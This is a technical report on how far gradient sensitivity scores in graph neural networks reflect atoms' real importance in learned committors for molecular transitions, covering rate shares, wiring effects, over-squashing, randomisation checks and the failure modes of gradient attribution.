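The squared gradient also appears in the physics of transitions. Kang, Trizio and Parrinello (2024), in *Computing the Committor with the Committor*, train a network to minimise a quantity called the Kolmogorov functional:

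$$K[q] = \left\langle \sum_i \frac{1}{m_i}\left\lVert\frac{\partial q}{\partial \mathbf{x}_i}\right\rVert^2 \right\rangle$$

The angle brackets denote a Boltzmann average, in which each configuration is weighted by its equilibrium probability, and $m_i$ is the mass of atom *i*. The masses appear because the original formula uses mass-scaled coordinates. Among all functions that are 0 in state A and 1 in state B, the true committor has the smallest *K*, and this minimum is proportional to the transition rate. This result assumes overdamped dynamics, in which friction is so strong that atoms have no momentum and move only in response to forces and random kicks.

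Weare and Dinner explain the link to the rate by counting the trajectories that cross a surface between A and B. In overdamped dynamics, the net current of these trajectories at any point equals the density of configurations times the diffusion coefficient times the gradient of *q*. The same total current crosses every surface of constant *q*. Averaging over all these surfaces, from *q* = 0 to *q* = 1, introduces a second factor of the gradient, which is why the gradient is squared.

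The same mathematics describes an electrical circuit. If *q* is the voltage in a conductor whose two ends are held at 0 and 1 volt, the current is proportional to the voltage gradient, and the heat produced is proportional to the square of that gradient. Because the voltage difference between the ends is 1 volt, the total heat is numerically equal to the total current. Any other voltage pattern with the same values at the ends would produce more heat.

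The conditions at the two ends are essential because a network that violates both by outputting 1/2 everywhere has *K* = 0, which is below the true minimum. *Committors and Reaction Rates from Trial Functions That Violate the Boundary Conditions* (2026) describes the difficulty of constructing functions that satisfy both conditions exactly. Kang and colleagues instead add a penalty to the training loss when the output differs from 0 in A or from 1 in B.

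### Each atom's share of the rate

Because *K* is a sum over atoms, each atom has its own term, and dividing that term by the total gives the atom's share of the rate. The formula below is derived here from the functional rather than taken from a publication:

$$\phi_i = \frac{\left\langle\lVert\partial q/\partial\mathbf{x}_i\rVert^2\right\rangle / m_i}{\sum_k \left\langle\lVert\partial q/\partial\mathbf{x}_k\rVert^2\right\rangle / m_k}$$

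The shares add up to 1 and do not change when the molecule rotates. Dividing by mass is correct if the friction per unit of mass is the same for all atoms. Otherwise, each atom's diffusion coefficient replaces $1/m_i$.

In this example, the three toy atoms a, b and c from the previous section are hydrogen, carbon and oxygen, and we treat their mean squared norms as those of a committor's gradients.

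| | a (hydrogen) | b (carbon) | c (oxygen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean norm | 12 | 14 | 10 |
| Mean squared norm | 144 | 198 | 150 |
| Mean squared norm divided by mass | 144 | 16.5 | 9.4 |
| Share of the rate | 84.8% | 9.7% | 5.5% |

The usual score ranks carbon first and hydrogen a close second, but hydrogen accounts for most of the rate because lighter atoms diffuse faster. Many graphs leave out hydrogen, and in those graphs the atoms' masses matter much less.

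Researchers have also divided the rate in related ways. Kang and colleagues, in later work with GNNs, split the functional by configuration instead of by atom. For a sodium and a chloride ion separating in water, they estimate that about 50 percent of the reactive trajectories pass through transition states in which one water molecule bridges the ions, and 40 percent through states with two. *Variational deep learning of equilibrium transition path ensembles* (2023) divides the rate among degrees of freedom according to how unusual the random kicks to each must be for a transition to occur. A coordinate unrelated to the reaction contributes nothing, because its kicks stay unbiased. *Information Thermodynamics of the Transition-Path Ensemble* (2021) measures a coordinate's relevance by its entropy production during transitions, which is a measure of irreversibility.

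All such divisions depend on the choice of coordinates. In a two-dimensional test system in the 2023 paper, a single angle accounted for the whole rate, but neither *x* nor *y* did alone. Similarly, if one dihedral angle drives a transition, a division by atoms splits the rate among the four atoms that define the angle. An atom's share is also not the amount by which the rate would fall if the atom were frozen, because freezing it would change the committor.

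Shares computed from a trained network contain errors. If the network satisfies the conditions in A and B exactly and the dynamics are reversible, *K* exceeds its minimum by the value of the functional for the error $q_\theta - q$, where $q_\theta$ is the network's committor. This excess limits how much a ripple like the one in the sine example can distort the shares. If *K* is 10 percent above its minimum, an atom with no real share could appear to have up to 9 percent (0.1/1.1).

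The usual node sensitivity score differs from the share of the rate in several ways:

| | Share of the rate | Usual score |
|---|---|---|
| Function | true committor *q* | the network's *z* or *q* |
| Value per snapshot | squared norm | norm |
| Mass | divides by it | ignores it |
| Average | Boltzmann ensemble | often the training data without weights |
| Scale | shares add up to 1 | largest score is 1 |

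If two atoms of equal mass have relative sensitivities of 1 and 0.5, and their gradients vary across snapshots in the same way, the first atom's share of the rate is four times the second's, even though its sensitivity is only twice as large.

Estimating the shares with mlcolvar takes little extra work. For each atom, the user squares the three gradient components of *q* (not *z*), adds them, and divides by the atom's mass. The user then averages the results over snapshots, using the same statistical weights that the training loss uses to correct for artificial forces.

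## How much of the score comes from the graph's wiring?

In a message-passing network, a node's sensitivity score depends partly on its position in the graph. A node with many neighbours has more routes to the output, so changing its input tends to change the output more, whatever the network has learned. In some simple networks, the wiring alone determines the whole ranking, so training cannot change it.

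### A gradient is a sum over walks

A walk is a series of steps along edges that may visit the same node more than once. In a two-layer network on the path a–b–c, the input of c can reach a only by the walk c → b → a, with one step per layer. By the chain rule, the derivative along a walk is the product of the derivatives of its steps. If several walks connect two nodes, their products add up. Park, Ryu and colleagues (2023), in *Non-backtracking Graph Neural Networks*, analyse sensitivity in this way. For a network with *L* layers,

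$$\frac{\partial h_i^{(L)}}{\partial h_j^{(0)}} = \sum_{\text{walks } s:\, j \to i}\;\prod_{l=1}^{L} \frac{\partial h_{s(l)}^{(l)}}{\partial h_{s(l-1)}^{(l-1)}}$$

where *s*(*l*) is the node that the walk reaches after *l* steps. Pooling multiplies each of these terms by the derivative of the output with respect to node *i*'s final features, and then adds up the results for all *i*.

As an example, suppose each node of the path has a self-loop, an edge from the node to itself, and each layer replaces a node's value with the average over the node and its neighbours, with no other weights. Nodes a and c then average two values and b averages three, so a step into a or c carries a factor of 1/2 and a step into b a factor of 1/3. After two layers, the value at a depends on a's own input through two walks, a → a → a and a → b → a, which contribute 1/4 and 1/6, for a total of 5/12.

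| Derivative of | input a | input b | input c |
|---|---|---|---|
| final value at a | 5/12 | 5/12 | 1/6 |
| final value at b | 5/18 | 4/9 | 5/18 |
| final value at c | 1/6 | 5/12 | 5/12 |
| mean-pooled output | 31/108 | 46/108 | 31/108 |

The middle node scores 48 percent higher than the end nodes on every input, although the network has no task. Adding trained weights does not change this ratio if the network stays linear. Suppose each node has several features and each layer multiplies them by a trained matrix. All nodes share the same matrices, so their gradients are the same vector multiplied by 31, 46 and 31. The relative sensitivities are therefore 0.67, 1 and 0.67 for any task on this graph.

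Other ways of combining messages change the gradients, but b's is still the largest. If each layer adds the values instead of averaging them, the gradients are proportional to the number of two-step walks that start at each node, which is 5, 7 and 5. The first example in this report, where each node adds its neighbours' average to its own value, has gradients of 1, 2 and 1.

Saber and Salehi-Abari (2025), in *Over-Squashing in GNNs and Causal Inference of Rewiring Strategies*, prove the walk-counting rule for linear networks in general. They divide the sensitivity of one node's final features to another node's input by the first node's sensitivity to all inputs. In a linear network that adds up messages, this fraction equals the number of walks between the two nodes divided by the number of walks from all nodes to the first, so anyone can compute it before training from just the list of edges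 and the number of layers. The equality fails for networks with non-linear functions, which can block some of the walks.

### The random-walk theorem

*Representation Learning on Graphs with Jumping Knowledge Networks* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2018) relates sensitivity in a non-linear network to random walks. It defines the influence score of node *y* on node *x* as the sum of the absolute values of all entries in the Jacobian of *x*'s final features with respect to *y*'s input. Dividing each score by the total over all *y* gives the influence distribution of *x*.

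Their theorem concerns a *k*-layer network in which each layer averages over a node and its neighbours, then applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In expectation, the influence distribution of *x* equals the distribution of a random walker's position after *k* steps from *x*. At each step, the walker stays at the current node or moves to one of its neighbours, with all these options equally likely.

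Mean pooling corresponds to starting the walker at a randomly chosen node. In the path example, the walker ends at a, b or c with probabilities 31/108, 46/108 and 31/108, which equal the gradients. After many steps, the probability of being at a node becomes proportional to its degree (its number of neighbours) plus one, here 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7. A deep network of this kind would therefore score nodes almost exactly by degree.

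Xu and colleagues' theorem assumes that every path through the network is open with the same probability. A path closes when any ReLU on it outputs zero, because no gradient passes through that ReLU. Under this assumption, closures reduce every walk's contribution by the same proportion, so the walks' relative contributions stay the same. Even if the assumption holds, the node sensitivity score may not follow the random walk exactly, because the proof averages the signed entries of the Jacobian, whereas the score takes a norm first.

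Even so, Xu and colleagues found that influence maps from trained networks looked much like random walks on the same graphs. With residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, the maps resembled "lazy" random walks, which tend to stay at the current node. The graph's shape also mattered, because a walk that starts in the dense core of a social network reaches almost every node within a few steps, while one that starts in a sparse, tree-like region stays nearby for longer.

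Training breaks the pattern when it opens paths selectively. For example, some units might respond only near an oxygen atom, so most open paths start there. Attention has a similar effect because it weights some neighbours more than others, which corresponds to a biased walk.

Separate weights for a node and its neighbours can reverse the ranking. Suppose one layer computes *s* times the node's own value plus *t* times its neighbours' average. After mean pooling on the path, the gradient is $(s+2t)/3$ at b and $(s+t/2)/3$ at the ends. With $s=t=1$, b scores twice as high as a. With $s=1$ and $t=-1/2$, b scores 0 and a scores 1/4. A network that learns to subtract a multiple of the neighbours' average from each node's value can therefore give the best-connected node the lowest score.

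### Distant nodes and over-squashing

The number of walks into a node often grows exponentially with the number of layers, so each distant node supplies a shrinking fraction of what arrives. Topping, Di Giovanni and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding over-squashing and bottlenecks on graphs via curvature*, derive an upper limit on its effect. If node *j* is *k* edges away from node *i*, then after *k* layers

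$$\left\lvert \frac{\partial h_i^{(k)}}{\partial h_j^{(0)}} \right\rvert \;\leq\; \bigl[\hat{A}^{k}\bigr]_{ij}\,(\alpha\beta)^{k}$$

Here α and β are the largest derivatives of the functions that update nodes and compute messages. The matrix $\hat{A}$ has an entry for every edge and self-loop, equal to 1 divided by the square root of the product of the two nodes' neighbour counts, counting each node as its own neighbour. For a and c in the path, the matrix factor is $\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{6}}\times\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{6}}=\tfrac16$, which is the derivative in the table above.

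In a binary tree, the matrix factor shrinks exponentially with distance. Topping and colleagues give it as $\tfrac12\,3^{-(k-1)}$ for nodes $k$ edges apart, or 1/486 at a distance of six edges. If self-loops are counted, it shrinks by a factor of 4 per edge instead of 3, because each inner node averages four values. They also prove that sensitivity is low, on average, across edges that act as narrow bridges between two parts of a graph.

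Researchers call this loss of distant information over-squashing. The bound is only an upper limit on sensitivity, and training can raise α and β to offset some of the decay. A low score for a distant node may therefore reflect the graph, the training or the task, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

A node scores exactly zero if the network has too few layers to carry its information to the output. In a path a–b–c–d with two layers and an output read from a, d scores zero because no two-step walk connects it to a. This would be true even if the target depended only on d. Topping and colleagues distinguish this problem, under-reaching, from over-squashing, which can occur in networks with more than enough layers. Pooling over all nodes avoids the exact zero because d then also affects the output through its own final features.

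### Pooling

Switching from mean to sum pooling multiplies the gradients by the number of nodes in the graph. This doesn't change the ranking within a graph, but it affects averages across graphs of different sizes, since mean pooling shrinks the gradients of larger graphs.

Maximum pooling keeps only the largest final value, so its gradient is the table row for the node with that value. With inputs of 1, 0 and 4, the two-layer averaging network ends with 1.08 at a, 1.39 at b and 1.83 at c. The largest value is at c, so the gradients are 1/6, 5/12 and 5/12. If the inputs of a and c are swapped, the largest value is at a and the gradients reverse. The data therefore affect the scores, but b still has the highest average, 5/12 against 7/24 for the ends if both cases are equally common. A node too far from the one with the largest value to affect it has a gradient of zero for that graph.

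### Positions and cutoffs in molecular graphs

The examples so far use derivatives with respect to node features. For an atom's position, the gradient is a sum of vectors, one for each edge that touches the atom. More neighbours mean more vectors, but the vectors can cancel.

For example, let the output be the sum of the distances a–b and b–c. The gradients at a and c always have norm 1. If the three atoms lie on a straight line with b in the middle, moving b along the line lengthens one distance as much as it shortens the other, and moving it sideways changes neither to first order, so b scores 0. If the angle at b is 109.5°, as in many carbon chains, b scores 1.15. The best-connected atom can rank first or last depending on the molecule's shape, so counting neighbours is a less reliable guide to the wiring effect for position gradients than for feature gradients.

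The number of neighbours also depends on a cutoff the researcher chooses. For alanine dipeptide, Kang and colleagues use a cutoff of 1 nm, which exceeds the length of the molecule, so each of the ten heavy atoms has the other nine as neighbours. Averaging that ignored distances would give all ten the same score, so differences in degree cannot explain the ranking. A shorter cutoff would give atoms in the middle of the molecule more neighbours than atoms at the ends.

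According to the supplement, the networks for alanine dipeptide and sodium chloride also differ from the general formula by taking the minimum of the incoming messages instead of their average. For each feature, the gradient then passes only through the neighbour whose message has the smallest value.

For ions in water, Kang and colleagues pool only over the reacting atoms. A water molecule can then affect the output only by sending messages to those atoms, directly or through other water molecules. In the path example, if the output is only the final value at a, the gradients for a, b and c become 5/12, 5/12 and 1/6, and c drops from a tie with a to 40 percent of a's score.

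The network also multiplies each message by a factor that falls smoothly to zero at the cutoff $R_c$:

$$f(d) = \tfrac12\left[1+\cos\left(\pi d/R_c\right)\right]$$

With the 0.6 nm cutoff used for calcium carbonate, the factor is 0.5 at 0.3 nm and 0.07 at 0.5 nm. Water molecules between 0.6 and 0.7 nm from the ions have no direct edge to them, so their messages are multiplied by this factor twice. A plot in the supplement shows that the largest sensitivity of the water oxygens falls as their distance from the ion pair approaches the cutoff, and is negligible beyond it.

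Kang and colleagues made this plot to show that water molecules can enter and leave the graph without making the output jump, and it supports that claim. It is weak evidence that distant water has little effect on the reaction, because the architecture is designed to suppress distant water. Retraining with a larger cutoff would help show whether the decay comes from the architecture or the reaction. If the decay moved outward with the cutoff, the cutoff would be its main cause.

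### Does sensitivity show which information a network uses?

Several recent papers treat the Jacobian as the standard measure of how far information travels in a GNN. *Graph Rewiring in GNNs to Mitigate Over-Squashing and Over-Smoothing* (2026) describes over-squashing as a rapid decay of Jacobian sensitivity with distance, and *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) reports that researchers typically consider Jacobian sensitivity the most faithful measure.

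Bamberger, Gutteridge and colleagues (2025), in *On Measuring Long-Range Interactions in Graph Neural Networks*, turn it into a single number, the range. For a node *u*, this is the average distance to all nodes, weighted by their influence on *u*:

$$\hat\rho_u = \frac{\sum_v \left|\partial h_u/\partial x_v\right|\, d(u,v)}{\sum_v \left|\partial h_u/\partial x_v\right|}$$

In the path example, the range is 0.75 edges for a and 0.56 for b. In synthetic tasks with a known range, the range of sufficiently deep networks approached the true value during training and their errors became small, so the wiring did not prevent them from learning the right pattern.

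On real data, the results depended on the task. In VOCSuperpixels, where the network labels regions of an image, the range of message-passing networks rose during training to about 2 or 3 edges. Networks with global attention reached about 10 and performed better. On two peptide tasks, the range of message-passing networks stayed near 1 after the first pass over the data, and networks with longer ranges did no better. Bamberger and colleagues infer that the peptide tasks are mostly local. The comparison between architectures is stronger evidence for this than the steady range, since the graph's wiring could also keep the range near 1.

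They also point out that the gradient of a graph-level output, which the node sensitivity score uses, has one entry per node input and contains no information about pairs of nodes. For example, at $u=4$, $v=3$, the functions $uv$ and $3u+4v$ have the same gradient, (3, 4), although the inputs interact only in $uv$. Detecting the interaction requires second derivatives.

In *Oversmoothing, "Oversquashing", Heterophily, Long-Range, and More*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica (2025) object to inferring a problem from low sensitivity. They use a regular grid as a counterexample, since sensitivity between opposite corners decays as layers are added even though the grid has no narrow bridges. They also cite work on networks that learn to drop some messages. This lowered sensitivity but improved performance, presumably because the network lost information it didn't need.

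High sensitivity doesn't guarantee that a network can use the information either. The average of ten numbers has a derivative of 0.1 with respect to each of them, but nobody can recover them from the average. In *gLSTM*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) show that storage can fail separately from sensitivity. In their test, a central node receives a key and a value from each neighbour in the first layer, then must return the value that belongs to a queried key. Because the query arrives only in the second layer, the node has to store all the pairs. *Position* (2026) questions whether over-squashing matters in practical applications at all.

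Given these objections, a high score shows that the output responds to an atom, but not that the network can distinguish that atom's contribution from its neighbours'. A low score may come from the wiring, from a task that doesn't need the atom, or from saturation.

### The randomised-weights check

One way to measure the effect of the wiring is to recompute the scores after replacing all the trained weights with random numbers. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced this check for image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). If an attribution hardly changes when the weights become random, it cannot explain what the network learned. They also compared attributions from networks trained on the correct labels with those from networks trained on randomly shuffled labels.

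Plain gradients passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients at each ReLU, failed because its maps stayed almost the same after randomisation. Integrated Gradients and gradient × input gave mixed results. The signs of their attributions changed almost at once, but the ranking by absolute value stayed similar for much longer.

Plain gradients passed the image tests, but this is only partly reassuring for GNNs. Interior pixels all have the same number of neighbours, so image tests cannot reveal an effect of degree. The node sensitivity score also discards signs, which changed more than any other part of the attributions from the methods with mixed results. In the linear networks above, the score would fail completely, because random weights give the same relative sensitivities as trained ones.

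*GNN-VIEW* (Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues, 2026) applies the check to a weather-forecasting GNN. They randomised all the weights with five different seeds, then compared the trained network's attribution maps with those of each random network, and the random networks' maps with each other. The second comparison shows how much similarity the architecture and the input produce without training. For a forecast of Hurricane Laura, the trained network's maps were always less similar to the random networks' maps than the random networks' maps were to each other. The results were similar for 50 random predictions and for the 50 with the largest errors, with a cap to keep one variable from dominating.

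This is good evidence that training changes attributions in a large GNN, but Lucatelli and colleagues tested Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, not the gradient norm. Their choice of Pearson's correlation is also useful for other graphs. Most inputs are too far from a given prediction to influence it, so their attributions are near zero in every network. They use Pearson's correlation, which compares the values themselves, because a rank correlation would count these near-zero attributions as agreement.

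The result also depends on how many layers are randomised. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) criticises the version that starts at the output and randomises one layer after another. The lower layers keep much of their activity, so a good attribution may rightly stay similar. Noisy attributions can also score well because noise makes any two attributions look different. Randomising all layers and comparing several seeds, as in the weather study, reduces both problems.

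For a molecule, the check would use the same snapshots, cutoff and architecture with perhaps five sets of random weights. If the trained model ranks the atoms in much the same order as the random models do, or in order of their number of neighbours, the ranking probably reflects the wiring. With only ten atoms, however, two unrelated rankings have a rank correlation beyond ±0.65 about one time in twenty, so one match is weak evidence. The top atoms may also matter even when the rankings match, since an atom in the middle of a molecule may both have many neighbours and drive the transition. Training the same architecture on a different property of the same snapshots, such as a distance at one end of the molecule, would help to distinguish the effect of the wiring from the atom's role in the transition. If the middle atom still ranked first, the wiring would be the likelier explanation.

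## When does the gradient misstate a node's importance within one graph?

Even when training rather than wiring determines the gradient, the gradient can rank a graph's nodes in an order that few users would accept as their order of importance. Sometimes the learned function causes this, because the gradient is a rate of change at one point and gives little information about larger changes. In other cases, the training data do not determine the gradient, so equally accurate networks rank the nodes differently.

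### Saturation

Suppose two nodes hold the numbers $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the output is $\min(x_1+x_2,\,1)$. At (1, 1) the sum is 2, so a small change in either node doesn't change the output, and the gradient is (0, 0). Yet the output of 1 comes entirely from these two nodes, since it would be 0 if both were 0.

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, build this function from a single ReLU and point out that setting one input to 0 also leaves the output at 1. Removing nodes one at a time therefore fails in the same way as the gradient. Removing both together works, but a graph of 100 nodes has 4,950 pairs to try.

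Saturation inside a network can change the ranking of nodes as well as the size of their scores. If a third node adds $0.1x_3$ to the output, the gradient at (1, 1, 1) is (0, 0, 0.1). The third node ranks first although it contributes only 0.1 to the output of 1.1. A final sigmoid, by contrast, leaves the ranking within one graph unchanged.

A GNN is likely to saturate when a graph contains more evidence than the prediction needs. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that Faber and colleagues found this problem in benchmarks that plant a known pattern in each graph. If part of the pattern is enough for the right answer, the network may not use the rest. A test that requires an attribution method to highlight the whole pattern then penalizes the method unfairly.

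*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* formalizes the objection as a requirement called completeness, under which the attributions must add up to the difference between the output and its value at the baseline. Here that difference is 1, but the gradients add up to 0. Integrated Gradients meets the requirement and gives each node 0.5, though when the nodes are atoms it needs a reference structure as the baseline.

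### Interactions

If the output is $x_1x_2$ and the node values are (0, 3), the gradient is (3, 0). The first node gets the whole score although its value is 0. These scores describe sensitivity correctly, because raising $x_1$ would raise the output at a rate of 3, while changing $x_2$ alone would have no effect. But in a product of two node values, each node's score is the size of the other node's value, so a high score may reflect a large value at the other node.

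Such products are common in GNNs for molecules. SchNet, for example, multiplies a neighbour's features by a function of its distance. When either factor is close to zero, the gradient with respect to the other is small, so the other appears unimportant.

Inputs can also interact through minimum and maximum functions. The gradient of $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at (1, 3) is (1, 0), because only the smaller input determines the output. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline also gives all the credit to $x_1$. A method from economics that averages over the orders in which the inputs could change gives each input half the credit. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* calls the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

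Baldassarre and Azizpour (2019), in *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks*, show the effect in a GNN that predicts how a disease spreads. Each node is a sick or healthy person, and a sick person infects every neighbour who is not immune, except across edges marked as virtual. When a healthy person had two sick neighbours and the network combined messages by taking their maximum, all three attribution methods they tested identified only one of the neighbours.

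With sums instead of maxima, the methods found both neighbours. However, the summing network wrongly predicted the state of an immune person surrounded by sick neighbours, so changing the architecture to get a fuller explanation can reduce accuracy. Baldassarre and Azizpour suggest keeping the maximum and searching for all inputs that would lead to a similar prediction if they were the largest. The methods could also miss relevant neighbours in the alanine dipeptide network of Kang and colleagues, which takes the minimum of the incoming messages.

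### Lost sign

The output $3x_1-3x_2$ has gradient (3, −3), so both nodes have a norm score of 3. The norm doesn't show that increasing $x_1$ raises the output while increasing $x_2$ lowers it.

In the disease example, the gradient for an immune person is negative on the "immune" feature, which correctly indicates that the person would become infected without immunity. Baldassarre and Azizpour define their score as the squared norm of the gradient but plot the raw gradients because the signs add useful context. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients, did not show the role of immunity at all.

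*Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) reports a similar result for edges. In a test where some evidence counted against the predicted class, signed gradients recovered the correct explanation. GNNExplainer, a method that learns which edges to keep, kept the supporting evidence but could not distinguish evidence against the class from irrelevant evidence. When there are only two classes, explaining the other class reveals the evidence against the predicted one.

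The norm also discards the direction of an atom's gradient in space. Suppose two atoms on a line both score 10. Shifting both by 0.1 Å in the same direction along the line changes the output by 2 if both gradients are 10, but leaves it unchanged if they are 10 and −10. Drawing the gradients as arrows on the molecule would show the difference. For distances and angles, mlcolvar can report a signed mean alongside the mean absolute value and the root mean square.

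### Discrete inputs

Many chemical GNNs use one-hot encoding, which represents an atom's element as a list of zeros with a single 1. With three elements, carbon is (1, 0, 0), nitrogen is (0, 1, 0) and oxygen is (0, 0, 1). For a carbon atom, the derivative with respect to the second number measures the effect of making the atom slightly nitrogen while it remains fully carbon, which cannot happen.

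The norm can then give a high score to an atom whose element makes no difference to the output. For example, atom A might add 4 times the sum of its three numbers to the output, while atom B adds 3 times its nitrogen number.

| | Atom A | Atom B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (4, 4, 4) | (0, 3, 0) |
| Norm | 6.9 | 3 |
| Effect of replacing carbon with nitrogen | 0 | 3 |
| Norm after subtracting the mean of the three entries | 0 | 2.4 |

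Atom A ranks first, yet it always adds 4 because its three numbers always sum to 1. Subtracting the mean from the gradient removes the part that corresponds to a change in this sum. The corrected gradient still describes only tiny changes, so it is safer to substitute each element and rerun the network, as long as the new molecule makes chemical sense.

That condition is hard to meet. Baldassarre and Azizpour note that replacing one atom or bond can turn a molecule into a different compound or an impossible one. To test explanations of a solubility model, they chose chemically valid changes by hand, such as turning a single carbon–oxygen bond into a double one. Their disease example shows that the derivative can mislead even when the prediction is correct. In it, a healthy person becomes infected because of a sick neighbour, but the squared gradient assigned high relevance to the healthy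 person, because being "more sick" at the start would have raised the output.

Methods that scale the features between zero and their actual values compute gradients at even stranger inputs. *WOMBAT* (2026), a benchmark of molecules with known answers, describes an atom outside the planted pattern that received more attribution than two atoms inside it. This happened because the atom's gradient spiked when the features were at about 98 percent of their actual values, an input that matches no real molecule.

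Edges can also be discrete. *Reliable Graph Neural Network Explanations Through Adversarial Training* (2021) points out that a program cannot directly calculate a gradient for a matrix that records only which edges exist. If the edges carry no features, a gradient method assigns them no importance, even when an edge's presence determines the answer.

None of this affects derivatives with respect to atomic positions, because positions vary continuously. The elements also stay fixed during a simulation, so the discrete inputs are no reason to distrust the score for committors.

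### Gradients that jump

A single ReLU, $\max(0,\,x-10)$, outputs 0 at $x=9.99$ and 0.01 at $x=10.01$, but its gradient jumps from 0 to 1. Shrikumar and colleagues object that such jumps produce misleading scores. A deep network combines many such jumps.

In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs for networks with one input, 200 ReLU units per layer and random weights. With 24 layers, the gradients at neighbouring inputs looked like unrelated random numbers. They prove that the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs is $1/2^L$ for a network with *L* layers. A typical ReLU unit is active for half of all inputs but for both inputs in only a quarter of pairs, so each layer halves the fraction of one input's active paths that are also active for the other.

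| Layers | Plain network | With residual connections |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| 24 | 0.00000006 | 0.001 |

The last column uses their formula $(3/4)^L$ for networks without batch normalization, a step that rescales each layer's values. With batch normalization and a small weight on each layer's contribution, the predicted correlation is 0.7 even at 100 layers.

The analysis applies to fully connected networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the problem. Molecular GNNs usually have only a few layers, and the SchNet update has a residual connection, so gradients in these models should be much more stable than in the 24-layer network.

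Smooth activation functions also help. The softplus function $\ln(1+e^{x-10})$ resembles the ReLU above, but its slope rises only from 0.4975 to 0.5025 between 9.99 and 10.01. mlcolvar's developers report that sensitivity analysis works well with smooth functions such as the shifted softplus, which is softplus minus a constant. To check a particular model, one can move all atoms by random amounts of about 0.01 Å and see whether the ranking changes.

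### Redundant inputs

If two inputs are equal in all the data, a network can use either of them, or any combination with the right total weight.

| Model | Output when $x_1=x_2=a$ | Size of the gradient for $x_1$, $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | *a* | 1, 0 |
| $x_2$ | *a* | 0, 1 |
| $10x_1-9x_2$ | *a* | 10, 9 |

The three models have the same training error and the same test error, but they rank the inputs differently. The third model's scores are much larger because it has two strong, opposite effects that cancel whenever the inputs are equal.

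In such a case, the random initial weights alone may determine the ranking. Suppose we train the model $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ by gradient descent to output *a*. Because the inputs are equal, every training step changes both weights by the same amount, so their difference stays constant. Weights that start at 3 and −1 end at 2.5 and −1.5, which ranks $x_1$ first, and swapping the starting values ranks $x_2$ first. A penalty on large weights would move both towards 0.5.

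*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) proves a general version of this. Suppose the data lie on a smooth surface with fewer dimensions than the input space, such as the line $x_1=x_2$ in the plane. Any smooth function on that surface can be extended to the whole input space with any derivatives at right angles to the surface. Data on the surface therefore fix the gradient only along the surface. The paper is about classifiers, but the theorem covers any smooth function, so it applies to regression too.

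In their example, a bank scores loan applicants with weights of 0.9 on gender and 0.1 on income, so the gradient exposes the discrimination. The bank then adds a third input, taxes paid, which are always 0.4 times income, and adds 1,000 × (0.4 × income − taxes) to the score. This term is zero for every applicant, so no decision changes, but the weights on gender, income and taxes are now 0.9, 400.1 and −1,000. The gradient now makes the score appear to depend almost entirely on finances.

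Anders and colleagues also retrained image classifiers so that the attribution maps showed the number 42, which changed accuracy by only about 0.2 percent. A chemist has no reason to manipulate a network this way, but Anders and colleagues argue that ordinary training doesn't determine the gradient in the directions this retraining altered, so the gradient there is essentially random.

### An example from physics

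Ordinary training can produce such gradients. In *Understanding Machine-learned Density Functionals* (Li, Snyder and colleagues, 2014), a model predicts the kinetic energy of particles in a one-dimensional box from their density, which describes where they are likely to be. The input has 500 numbers, one per grid point, but the densities come from a family of potentials with nine parameters, so they vary in at most nine independent directions around any given density.

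A model trained on 100 examples of a single particle had an average energy error of 0.13 kcal/mol, well below the 1 kcal/mol that chemists usually want. But the derivative of its predicted energy with respect to the density was noisy and highly inaccurate. Li and colleagues then kept only the part of the derivative along directions in which nearby training densities varied, and this part agreed closely with the exact derivative.

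The same group had reported the problem in *Finding Density Functionals with Machine Learning* (2011), and *Orbital-free Bond Breaking via Machine Learning* (2013) found it again for molecules stretched until they break. In the second case, the data depended on a single distance, so they varied in only one direction around each example. These models use kernel regression, which predicts from similarity to the training examples, rather than a GNN. But a different type of model would not fix the problem, because the data lack the necessary information.

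### Stiff bonds and similar neighbours

The positions of two bonded atoms are nearly redundant. Suppose the atoms move together along a line over a typical range of 1 Å, while the bond length varies by only 0.03 Å. Swapping one atom's position for the other's, with a constant correction for the average bond length, changes the prediction by about 0.03 Å. That change accounts for less than 0.1 percent of the variance, but the swap moves the entire score from one atom to the other. Training that stops with an error of 1 percent need not favour either version.

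For alanine dipeptide, the data give little information about most of the gradient. The molecule's ten heavy atoms have 30 coordinates, six of which describe its overall position and orientation. A network that uses only distances ignores those six. Of the other 24 degrees of freedom, 17 are bond lengths and bond angles, which hardly change. The remaining seven are twists, but some of these are stiff too, since parts of the molecule stay nearly flat.

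Nodes with similar features cause the same ambiguity in message passing. Take the path a–b–c from earlier, with mean pooling and a layer that adds *s* times a node's own value to *t* times its neighbours' average. If all three nodes always hold the same value, only the sum $s+t$ affects the output. The following networks then make identical predictions:

| *s* | *t* | Score of a | Score of b | Score of c |
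|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

The middle node can tie with the others, rank first or score zero. Real neighbours are rarely identical, but the more similar their features are, the less evidence the data provide for choosing one row over another.

### Reducing the ambiguity

Anders and colleagues propose the same kind of projection as Li and colleagues. For each input, they find its nearest neighbours in the training data, fit a flat surface through them, and discard the part of the gradient perpendicular to that surface. In the two-input example, this turns the three models' gradients, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (10, −9), into (0.5, 0.5). A simpler measure for a rigid group of atoms is the vector sum of their gradients, which gives the response to shifting the whole group. In the two-input example, the sum is 1 for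 all three models.

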